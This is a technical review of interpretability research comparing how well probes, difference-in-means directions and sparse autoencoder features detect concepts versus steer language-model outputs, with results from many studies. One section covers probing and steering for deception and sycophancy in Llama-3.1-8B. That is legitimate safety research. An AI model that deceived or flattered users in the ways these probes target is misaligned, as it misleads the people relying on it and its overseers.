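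Shafran and Geva illustrate alignment with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They add a difference-in-means direction for green at one token of the prompt at a time, and calculate the first-order effect on the probability that the next word is "green". Because they measure the effect on the same prediction each time, responsiveness is the same wherever they make the edit.

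Editing at the word "green" has 3.2 times the effect of editing at the final token, seven tokens later, even though the final token has the highest capacity. The direction's alignment is 0.88 at "green" but only 0.14 at the final token. The direction is the same at both tokens, but the later layers turn it into different changes in the logits. The final token has more than three times the capacity of earlier positions. That figure must describe positions other than "green", because an alignment ratio of 6.3 and an effect ratio of 3.2 imply that the final token has only about twice the capacity of "green".

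They then asked whether the best direction for a concept is the same in different contexts. For each context, they calculated the direction

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)r

The part after the inverse is the gradient of the concept's expression. Multiplying it by the inverse favours directions that promote the concept without changing much else. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same kind of Fisher sensitivity to derive the steering directions themselves.

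In early layers, a concept's best directions in two different contexts were almost perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. In early layers, the best direction from one context gave less than 10% as much alignment in a second context as that context's own best direction. In late layers, it gave at most 40% as much.

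These figures set a demanding standard, because the best direction for one context can depend on details that no other context shares. A fixed direction may be much less effective than the best one in every context and still steer in most of them. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Picozzi computed one edit from four prompts and applied it unchanged to eight new prompts, in four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The aim was to make a model prefer true statements or avoid sycophancy. In all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength, the average preference on the new prompts moved the intended way. However, the smallest shift was 0.013 in log-odds, whereas the edits had shifted preferences on the original prompts by at least 0.05.

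*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable steering to the training examples. Each pair contains one example with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. If the differences point in many directions, the average represents few of them well, and adding it in every context is unlikely to steer the model reliably.

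Alignment also separates directions that change the output by the same total amount. For a small edit, α times capacity equals √(2·KL), so the formula becomes

change in expression ≈ √(2·KL) × responsiveness × alignment

Within one context, two directions with the same KL divergence can therefore differ only in alignment. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares 960 directions after scaling them to the same KL divergence. It measures alignment differently, as the cosine similarity between each direction and a steering vector computed from contrasting examples. In two of its three families of directions, the effect on the behaviour rose with this similarity, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.84. The third family consisted of random directions, all nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so their similarities varied too little to show a correlation with the effect.

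Going from a similarity of 0 to 0.30 added 44% of the steering vector's effect, and going from 0.30 to 1 added only another 27%. Directions quite different from the steering vector could therefore produce much of its effect, although none matched it. The three families also differ in other ways, so these pooled figures don't isolate the effect of similarity.

### What happens when one factor is low

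Shafran and Geva next measured how the factors combine in 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. They added each concept's difference-in-means direction at the last token or at one of the seven before it, and measured how much the concept's probability changed in the prediction at the last token. For each factor, they labelled the top quarter of cases high and the bottom quarter low, which gave eight combinations.

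Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment reversed the effect, so adding a concept's own direction made the concept less likely. When all three were low, the effect was practically zero. Such failures are common, since 26% to 31% of the cases in these eight groups had exactly one low factor.

For small edits, the formula already implies this pattern, because the product shrinks when any factor shrinks and becomes negative when the correlation is negative. The experiment shows that the pattern also holds for actual edits. The exact percentages depend on how widely each factor varies across the passages. Most web text is unrelated to any given concept, so the low-responsiveness group probably contains many contexts where the concept's tokens had almost no probability before the edit. The 95% drop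 therefore doesn't show that responsiveness matters more than capacity in general. In a conversation where refusing is already a plausible reply, capacity or alignment may well be the main constraint.

### Causal probes

If probes steer badly because they use directions with low capacity, preventing them from using those directions should help. Shafran and Geva do this with what they call causal probes. They compute G for many positions in the training sentences, measuring each position's effect on the current prediction and the next seven, and average the results. The eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues span a high-capacity subspace. They then train an ordinary logistic probe, projecting its weights back onto this subspace after every training step. Their main results use a subspace of 128 dimensions, between 3% and 4% of the residual stream's dimensions.

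In the two-entry example, this would mean removing b and training on c alone, which would lower accuracy but make steering far more effective. In the real models, median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so most of the information needed for detection was also in the high-capacity subspace.

In the steering comparison, each model continued 16 neutral openings for up to 50 tokens, with the direction added at every step. A language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The steering strength was chosen separately for each model, layer, concept and method, then scored on openings that had not been used to choose it.

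| Model | Median gain in steering score over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

The gains were largest in early and middle layers. They came mostly from stronger expression of the concept, and fluency improved only slightly. The steering strength was tuned for each method, so an ordinary probe's low capacity at unit length can't fully explain the gains. A more likely reason is that part of each step along an ordinary probe goes into directions that contribute little to the concept, and increasing the strength enlarges that part too. Restricting any probe to 128 dimensions also limits overfitting, which may account for some of the gain.

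Causal probes often performed about as well as the difference in means, so someone who only wants to steer could subtract one average from another and skip the Jacobians. The causal probes are more useful as evidence about why ordinary probes fail, and perhaps for someone who wants a single direction for both detection and steering. They also combine the two selection criteria. Because G contains no information about the concept, the intervention-based calculation only excludes directions that barely affect the output, and the labels still determine which of the remaining directions the probe uses.

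### Predicting the effect of removing an SAE feature

Picozzi applied the same Fisher sensitivity to SAE features in Pythia-410M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. Setting a feature to zero changes the activation by some vector Δh, so the predicted KL divergence is ½ΔhᵀGΔh. Picozzi ran 303 such ablations at layer 12, one active feature at a time, and measured the actual divergence. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation.

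Activation size does fairly well because ablating a more active feature makes a larger edit. Unlike G, it doesn't indicate how sensitive the later layers are to that feature's decoder direction. Neither quantity is a detection score such as AUROC, so the experiment doesn't test whether good detectors have large effects.

A large change in the output may also be unrelated to the intended behaviour. Picozzi therefore used separate texts to choose a set of target tokens, then measured what fraction of the total change in probability fell on them. The best predictor of this fraction was the square of the estimated effect on the target tokens, divided by ΔhᵀGΔh. Its rank correlation was 0.935, against 0.506 for attribution (the activation multiplied by the gradient). Attribution remained the better predictor of the raw size of the effect on the target. This makes sense because the raw effect depends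 partly on how strongly an edit changes the output, while dividing by ΔhᵀGΔh removes capacity from the estimate and leaves an indication of how selective the edit is.

The results come from one SAE with 57 features active in the test texts. They are about removing features that were already active, but steering often raises a feature well above its usual value or activates it where it would normally be zero.

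### Large edits and longer texts

The three factors, like attribution, are reliable only for small edits, and responsiveness can change a great deal during a large one. If the refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.001, the formula gives an increase of 0.007 for raising their logits by 7, but the softmax raises their probability to 0.52. A strong edit can overcome low responsiveness, provided the text stays coherent. Capacity and alignment also change, because the Jacobian changes as the activation moves.

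Picozzi measured how quickly such local predictions lose accuracy as edits get larger. The prediction, tested across 11 models, was how much more a plain gradient edit would disturb the output than a Fisher-corrected edit with the same effect on the target. At three increasing edit sizes, the Fisher-corrected edit's measured advantage was 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted one. The prediction was still useful at the largest size, but the decline matters because steering often uses the strongest edit that leaves the text readable.

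The token lists are a cruder approximation. Shafran and Geva count a token as belonging to a concept if it appears in the concept's training sentences but never in the neutral ones. With only 243 neutral sentences for training, unrelated words can easily end up on a list. The word "trust" would also drop off the list for expressions of trust if it appeared in a single neutral sentence. Some behaviours, such as lying, may have no characteristic words at all. The causal probes avoid these problems because neither the high-capacity subspace nor the judge's score depends on the token lists.

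For a reply of many tokens, the formula extends to later predictions by adding up the effects at each position, but Shafran and Geva calculate these effects while keeping the text in between fixed. During real generation, an edit that changes one word also changes the input to every later prediction. If steering makes a reply begin with "Sorry", for example, the refusal that follows may result as much from that word as from the continuing edit.

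They tested the product of the three factors during generation by using it to decide where to steer. Before each new token, they estimated the effect of adding the concept's direction at every position in the text so far, and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest estimates. The judged score was higher than when steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, and 44% higher on average. In Gemma-2-9B, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.27 out of 1. Steering the quarter with the lowest estimates gave scores 15.5% below those for random positions.

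The first-order estimates are therefore useful for ranking positions, even at strengths where the estimated size of the effect may be wrong. They require new gradient calculations for every generated token. The comparison was with a random quarter of the positions, so it doesn't show that this selection would work better than the usual practice of steering at every step.

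## Among directions learned from labelled examples, do the best detectors steer best?

The claim that better detectors steer better can be about methods, datasets or individual examples. As a claim about methods, it means that of several directions for the same behaviour, the one that detects it best also steers it best. As a claim about datasets, it means that a given method steers more strongly on behaviours that it detects more easily. As a claim about examples, it means that steering works on the texts where the direction gives a clear reading. Someone choosing between a probe and a difference in means needs to know whether the claim about methods is true, which evidence for either of the others doesn't show.

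### Removing what a probe can read

An early experiment compared properties of text by removing information about them from a model instead of adding it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained linear probes to read six grammatical properties of a word from the activations of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words. It then erased each property and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

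To erase a property, they train a linear classifier for it and project the activations so that this classifier can no longer predict the property from them. They then train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until the latest classifier's accuracy is within a percentage point of what always guessing the most common label would achieve. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

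| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
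| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the guessing rate, but erasing the boundary information did no damage. Elazar and colleagues also report that, across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87).

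The correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase boundaries. Accuracy is hard to compare between properties because guessing alone gets 86% on one and 11% on another. If we count only the accuracy above guessing, its rank correlation with the damage becomes 0.77. It falls to about 0.5 if we also subtract the damage from removing random directions. That subtraction matters because erasing grammatical role removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. With only six properties, all of these correlations are weak evidence.

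Even phrase boundaries mattered a little. In the main experiment, BERT was given the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about where a phrase starts or ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, slightly more than erasing random directions did. The experiment shows that a model may make little use of information that a probe can easily detect, but it doesn't show which direction to add to change the output.

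### Probes and differences in means for truthfulness

Two studies from 2023 compared directions for steering a model towards the truth. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, adding a direction to each head's output at every generated token.

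The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment." Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each kind of direction.

| Direction added | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

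Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction without truth labels, using pairs of statements or answers that contradict each other. The difference in means improved the score by 11.8 points. The probe improved it by 4.3 points, which was 3.6 more than the random direction. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. The probe is assumed to be the better detector here because it was trained for detection.

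Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured both detection and steering. They used simple statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and trained directions on one topic and tested them on another. To test steering, they gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled statements about Spanish words and then a third, followed by "This statement is:". They added the direction to the activations at the end of the third statement and measured how the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE changed. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

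| Training texts | 13B model: probe | 13B: difference in means | 70B model: probe | 70B: difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The table gives the effect of turning false statements into true ones, but Marks and Tegmark also tested turning true statements into false ones. Across both experiments, the difference in means beat the probe in 14 of 16 comparisons that used directions trained on true and false statements. The two exceptions were in the 70B model, where the probe's effect was already about 1.

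The probes and the differences in means classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy couldn't have predicted that one would steer much better than the other. This is not an example of the best detector steering badly.

Part of the gap in the 13B model may come from the size of the edit. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it moves the average false statement as far along that direction as the average true one. For the difference in means, the added vector is the full difference between the two averages. For a probe, it is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction, so the edit is smaller, and much smaller if the angle between the two directions is large. Li and colleagues' result doesn't have this problem because they tuned the strengths, and the difference in means still did better.

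Changing the training texts gave mixed results. Adding negated statements to the city data improved average accuracy and steering. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data made the directions more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it cut the steering effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. The effect hardly changed in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for the drop in the 13B model.

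The directions in the last row steer well, and they were also good detectors on the Spanish statements used for steering. They were learned from ordinary text that ends in a likely or an unlikely word, and the true Spanish statements are nearly always the more likely ones (the correlation is 0.95). They look like poor detectors because they do worse than chance on some of the truth datasets.

### Detection and steering for 500 concepts

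While truthfulness is a single concept, AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers 500. They took the concepts from a published list of SAE feature descriptions and tested each one in two instruction-tuned models, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They produced the training texts, tested detection and scored the steered replies as in the Golden Gate Bridge example.

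Besides probes and differences in means, the benchmark includes four ways to learn a single direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the positive examples vary most. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) does the same with differences between randomly paired examples. A supervised steering vector is trained so that adding it makes the model more likely to write the positive texts. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, has the same training goal, but its direction must also detect the concept. During training, how much of the direction is added depends on its highest readings on the text, while a penalty pushes the remaining readings towards zero.

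The benchmark also includes methods that don't add a fixed direction. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction that asks for the concept. Fine-tuning trains the model on the positive texts by changing all its weights, adding a small set of new weights (LoRA), or learning an edit to its activations (LoReFT).

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
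| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

The detection and steering rankings agree in part. ReFT-r1 and the difference in means are among the three best detectors and are the two best single directions for steering. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between these two and the probe, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than five times the probe's. PCA and LAT are far worse detectors than the probe but steer slightly better. Across the six methods that learn a single direction, the rank correlation between detection and steering is 0.26.

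At layer 31 of the larger model, the top three detectors rank in the opposite order for steering. The probe has the highest detection AUROC, at 0.942, followed by the difference in means at 0.921 and ReFT-r1 at 0.869. Their steering scores are 0.099, 0.158 and 0.401, respectively.

AUROC is a poor guide to steering here partly because the detection test is easy. A classifier that only counts the words in each text, without using the model's activations, reaches 0.914. A probe can therefore score well by detecting any trace of the words in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. A probe may also separate the training texts partly by writing style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones. The difference in means would contain the style too, but a probe gives extra weight to whatever separates the groups most cleanly.

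The supervised steering vector steers worst, even though it is trained for the effect it has when added. Scale may be part of the reason. The vector is trained to be added as it is, but the benchmark first multiplies it by a steering factor and by its largest reading on the detection texts. ReFT-r1's training is closer to the benchmark's method because it already ties the size of the edit to its readings.

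Detection scores are somewhat more useful for choosing the layer for a given method. For the difference in means, the four layers tested rank in the same order on detection and steering, with layer 20 of the larger model first and layer 31 last. ReFT-r1 also does worst at layer 31 on both measures. For the probe, the layer with the best detection has the worst steering, and the layer with the worst detection has the best steering, but its steering scores are all so low (0.091 to 0.108) that the order probably means nothing.

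None of the single directions steers as well as a prompt. ReFT-r1 comes close at layer 10 of the smaller model, where it scores 0.633 and prompting scores 0.698, but at layer 20 of the larger model it scores 0.630 and prompting scores 1.075.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared detection with steering for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model. They trained directions for deception, awareness that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), then tested each direction on data unlike its training data.

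They steered with three directions per behaviour: a difference in means and a logistic probe, which both treat every token alike, and an attention probe, which is a logistic probe that also learns which tokens to weight most. Their main measure of steering resembles Marks and Tegmark's. They apply steering to a transcript in the model's input, and the model classifies whether the transcript shows the behaviour. As before, a score of 1 equals the normal gap in the model's answers between transcripts without and with the behaviour.

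For high stakes, the logistic probe detected best, with an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.755 for the attention probe and 0.737 for the difference in means. The order was reversed for steering, where the difference in means had an effect of 1.34 at the highest strength, the attention probe 0.68 and the logistic probe 0.32. The steps may again be shorter for the probes, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the difference in means had an effect of 0.72 at half that strength, more than either probe had at the highest strength.

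The results for deception followed the same pattern, but less clearly. The logistic probe had the highest AUROC on the two test sets combined, 0.722. On the test set where characters have a reason to lie, the difference in means had an effect of 0.35 at the highest strength. On the other, its effect was only 0.05, and the logistic probe moved the model's verdict slightly the wrong way.

Of the three directions Bajwa and Poesio steered with for sycophancy, the attention probe was the best at both detecting and steering. This is probably because the training replies follow a template and differ mainly in one word near the end. The attention probe can focus on that word, but the other two directions average it with uninformative words. Bajwa and Poesio describe sycophancy as a reversal because a difference in means detected best and the attention probe steered best, but that difference in means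 used only the last token of each reply, and they never steered with it.

Bajwa and Poesio got different results when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the steered model's replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On the new data for deception and high stakes, the ratings barely changed for any direction. For sycophancy, the attention probe also had little effect, while the difference in means raised the ratings from about 1 to 9.42 at medium strength. But at that strength, the model's own verdict on transcripts moved away from sycophancy, and coherence fell to 4.17 out of 10.

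One direction can therefore beat another on one measure of steering and lose to it on the other. Marks and Tegmark measured the label a model gives to a statement, whereas Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues scored generated text. The difference in means beat the probe on both kinds of measure, but we can't infer the size of its lead on one from its lead on the other. Bajwa and Poesio's ratings come from 24 replies per setting and a judge that they did not check against human ratings. They also chose the layers to steer based on the effect of the difference in means, which gives that method a slight advantage.

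In robotics, too, a probe that predicted well failed to steer. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, to predict how much of a task remained. The probe explained 95% of the variance. Adding its direction to make the task look 20% further along had no visible effect on the readings in later layers, and it didn't bring the robot's actions closer to the ones due at that later point. The probe's reading also barely changed when the instruction named the wrong object. They trained a second probe whose reading did depend on the instruction, but they used the first one in the steering test. They didn't try a difference in means, so the failure may be specific to this probe rather than true of task progress in general.

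### Better separated datasets are easier to steer

With one method and many behaviours, detection becomes much more informative. Braun and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, using Llama-2-7B-chat. To measure how well each vector separates the two kinds of answer, they project the activations onto it and compute

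d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where the μ's are the means of the projected values and the σ²'s their variances. So d′ is the distance between the groups in units of their typical spread. If both groups have the same bell-shaped distribution, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. Unlike AUROC, d′ keeps rising after the groups have stopped overlapping.

Steering had larger effects on datasets with a higher d′ and backfired on fewer of their questions. The same was true of datasets where the differences between individual pairs of activations agreed more closely in direction. In the most steerable datasets, the projected activations formed two tight, separate clusters, while in the least steerable ones they overlapped heavily.

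The size of the edit may again explain part of this. In most of these experiments, Braun and colleagues added the difference in means at its full length, which is also the numerator of d′. A dataset whose groups lie further apart therefore tends to receive a larger edit and a higher score. Edit size is a weaker explanation for the finding about questions that backfire, because a longer vector doesn't by itself push more of them the right way.

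How well steering worked seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the exact direction. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, which differed, for example, in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour. Some of the vectors were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was clearly better, and all tended to do well or badly on the same datasets.

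This is consistent with the results for probes. Some behaviours may have a clear linear representation that every reasonable method can both read and use, even though, for each behaviour, the direction that separates the examples best isn't the one that changes the output most. A researcher can use d′ to guess which behaviours are worth trying to steer with a difference in means, but it would be a poor reason to switch from the difference in means to a probe. The evidence so far comes from one model and two-choice questions, and shifting the choice between two answers is easier than changing a whole reply.

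### Steering can fail on individual examples

Braun and colleagues' vectors shifted the model towards the intended answer on average, but shifted it away on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Steering raises the vector's own reading by the same amount on every question, so the reading can't be used to predict these failures. They are rarer when the average d′ is good, but the average doesn't show where they will occur.

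It might still be possible to predict how a question will respond to steering from its reading beforehand. A question whose activation already lies near the positive group might respond differently from one near the negative group. Braun and colleagues compared datasets, so their results can't show whether this is so. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that the reading alone would not be enough, because the same direction can raise a concept's probability in one context and lower it in another, depending on how the later layers respond.

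## Which sparse autoencoder features steer, and how should they be selected?

SAE features did poorly on the AXBENCH steering benchmark. Each concept came from the description of an SAE feature, and steering Gemma-2-9B with that feature scored 0.191 out of 2 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, against 0.322 and 0.158 for the difference in means. Wu and colleagues also tried the feature with the highest AUROC for detecting each concept, which scored about the same (0.186 and 0.143). Both rules choose a feature by what it detects, so the low scores could mean either that SAE features are poor steering targets or that these rules pick the wrong features.

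### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues argue that the problem is how features are selected. They give each feature two scores, both based on L, the list of 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction.

The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are also the ones it would promote. From 20 to 100 texts that activate the feature strongly, Arad and colleagues take the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens,

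input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score measures what happens when someone turns the feature up. The model reads "In my experience," while the researchers raise the feature by ten times the largest feature value at that point. Of the tokens in L, they take the one that the model ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens,

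P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without

The rank hardly matters. A token with a probability of at least 0.01 must be among the top 100, so in Gemma-2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens the first factor is at least 0.9996. Before the intervention, P is close to zero because the opening is neutral. The output score is therefore roughly the highest probability that the strongly steered model assigns to any token in L.

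Two features illustrate the difference. A feature at layer 8 has variants of "primary" at the top of L, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When it is raised moderately, the model continues "She saw a" with an ordinary sentence about a teacher. When it is raised much further, the model repeats "school". A feature at layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of L, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best strength, the model writes about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess, and at a higher strength it repeats "hair".

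The layer 8 feature is active when the model has just read "primary", so raising it seems to make the model predict what usually follows that word, such as "school". Some features with high input and output scores behave similarly. One has "contact" at the top of L, but steering with it produces "lenses", which is further down the list. Arad and colleagues found that steering with a feature that has a high input score tends to produce words that often occur next to its top token, whatever its output score.

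Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, most had one score near zero. Input scores were high and output scores near zero in the first half of the layers, the reverse was true in the last third, and both were low in between.

A feature with a low input score can still be a good detector. The "hair" feature might be active in contexts where "hair" is a likely next word, and so predict the word very well, but its input score would still be 0 if the word itself never activated it. The two scores distinguish features that respond to a word from features that make the model produce it, but they don't show that features with a high AUROC steer badly.

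### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 neutral openings by 20 tokens and counted the tokens from L in each continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all sampled features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random gave no significant gain. Filtering by output score also raised the average within the later layers, where it was about 0.8 before filtering, so the gain does not come only from selecting late-layer features.

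This test favours the output score because the score and the count both use the list L. AXBENCH is more independent of the score because its judge looks for a concept described in words. Its concepts come from the descriptions of SAE features at the steered layer, so layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B each have their own list of 500 concepts, with one feature assigned to each concept. Arad and colleagues averaged the steering scores of the features that passed each threshold.

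| Features or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, as AXBENCH reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1, as AXBENCH reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' own run without a filter, which is the right baseline. The gains are larger compared with AXBENCH's figures for SAEs, at 2.9 times and 3.4 times, but filtering doesn't account for all of that improvement. At layer 31, the score had already risen from AXBENCH's 0.140 to 0.387 in the run without a filter.

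Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher baseline. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined its marks in a different order. AXBENCH takes the harmonic mean of each reply's three marks and then averages over replies. Arad and colleagues average each mark over the replies and then take the harmonic mean, which gives a score at least as high. Suppose one fluent reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the opposite. Their marks for concept, instruction and fluency are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Under AXBENCH's method, both replies score 0, and so does their average. Averaging the marks first gives (1, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

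The comparison with other methods is unreliable for the same reason. The filtered features score higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but ReFT-r1's score comes from AXBENCH's run and might well rise under the new scoring too. Arad and colleagues report that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that is the ratio to LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and SAEs reach 87% of its score.

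The filter also changes which concepts are averaged, because each concept has only one assigned feature and is dropped if that feature is removed. Arad and colleagues don't state how many of the 500 concepts at each layer remain. The number may be small at layer 20, just before the middle of the model's 42 layers, where output scores tend to be low. As the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1, the average score at that layer falls from 0.373 to 0.338, then rises to 0.546. An average over few concepts could easily vary this much. The other methods' scores still cover all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are easy, perhaps because a single word expresses them, the difference in means might also score higher on them.

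The test therefore supports using the output score to decide whether a given feature is worth steering with, but it doesn't show that the score can be used to find a good feature for a particular concept. Testing that would require comparing several candidate features for the same concept.

### A detection-based rule that finds features that steer

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good steering from SAE features that they selected mainly by detection. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. Then they scored every pair of feature and tag with a version of F1, a standard measure of how well predictions match labels:

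F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with the tag that the feature flags, FN the number with the tag that it misses, and FP the number without the tag that it flags. In ordinary F1, w is 1. Jørgensen and Hansen set w so that the score equals the F1 the feature would have if only one post in a thousand carried the tag, which usually makes a false positive lower the score much more than a false negative does.

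This can reverse the AUROC ranking. Suppose feature A flags 95% of the baseball posts and 1% of the others, while feature B flags 60% of the baseball posts and 0.01% of the others. The AUROC computed from these binary flags is 0.97 for A and 0.80 for B. But if one post in a thousand is about baseball, A flags about ten other posts for every baseball post it flags, so its F1 is 0.16, while B's is 0.71.

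Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping each feature at a separately tuned strength, and scored the replies as AXBENCH does. With the tags from several forums, the average score was similar to the score AXBENCH reported for LoRA, but below prompting. In one example, they asked how to say "good evening" in French while raising a feature for alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking.

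Changes in the evaluation don't seem to explain this improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features using the features' published descriptions, and these scored about as low as in AXBENCH. Easier labels explain part of the improvement, because prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the published descriptions. But the selected features still steered better than random ones when both groups were tested with the published descriptions.

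Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, which Jørgensen and Hansen call surprising because the rest of the procedure measures only detection. Some causal information may have come from the settings, since they tuned w and the minimum number of posts by checking how well the chosen features steered. They did this tuning at layer 32 with seven of the forums, and did not use layer 17 or the other four forums. The procedure did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with the available SAEs.

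### Why the two results may not conflict

Arad and colleagues conclude that activations poorly predict which features steer, while Jørgensen and Hansen used activations to find many features that do. The findings differ partly because the filter that Jørgensen and Hansen removed was mild. In Arad and colleagues' run, a threshold of 0.001 improved the AXBENCH score by 27% at layer 20 and by 7% at layer 31. The large gain at layer 20 appeared only at a threshold of 0.1, which Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test.

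They also measure detection differently. The input score is high when a feature responds to the same words it would promote. The tag-matching score is high when a feature stays active through much of a post on a topic and is rarely active elsewhere. The "primary" feature scores well on the first measure but would probably score badly on the second, because few posts contain the word more than a handful of times. A feature that tracks a topic through a whole post may be more useful to the model for choosing its next words, and therefore more likely to influence them.

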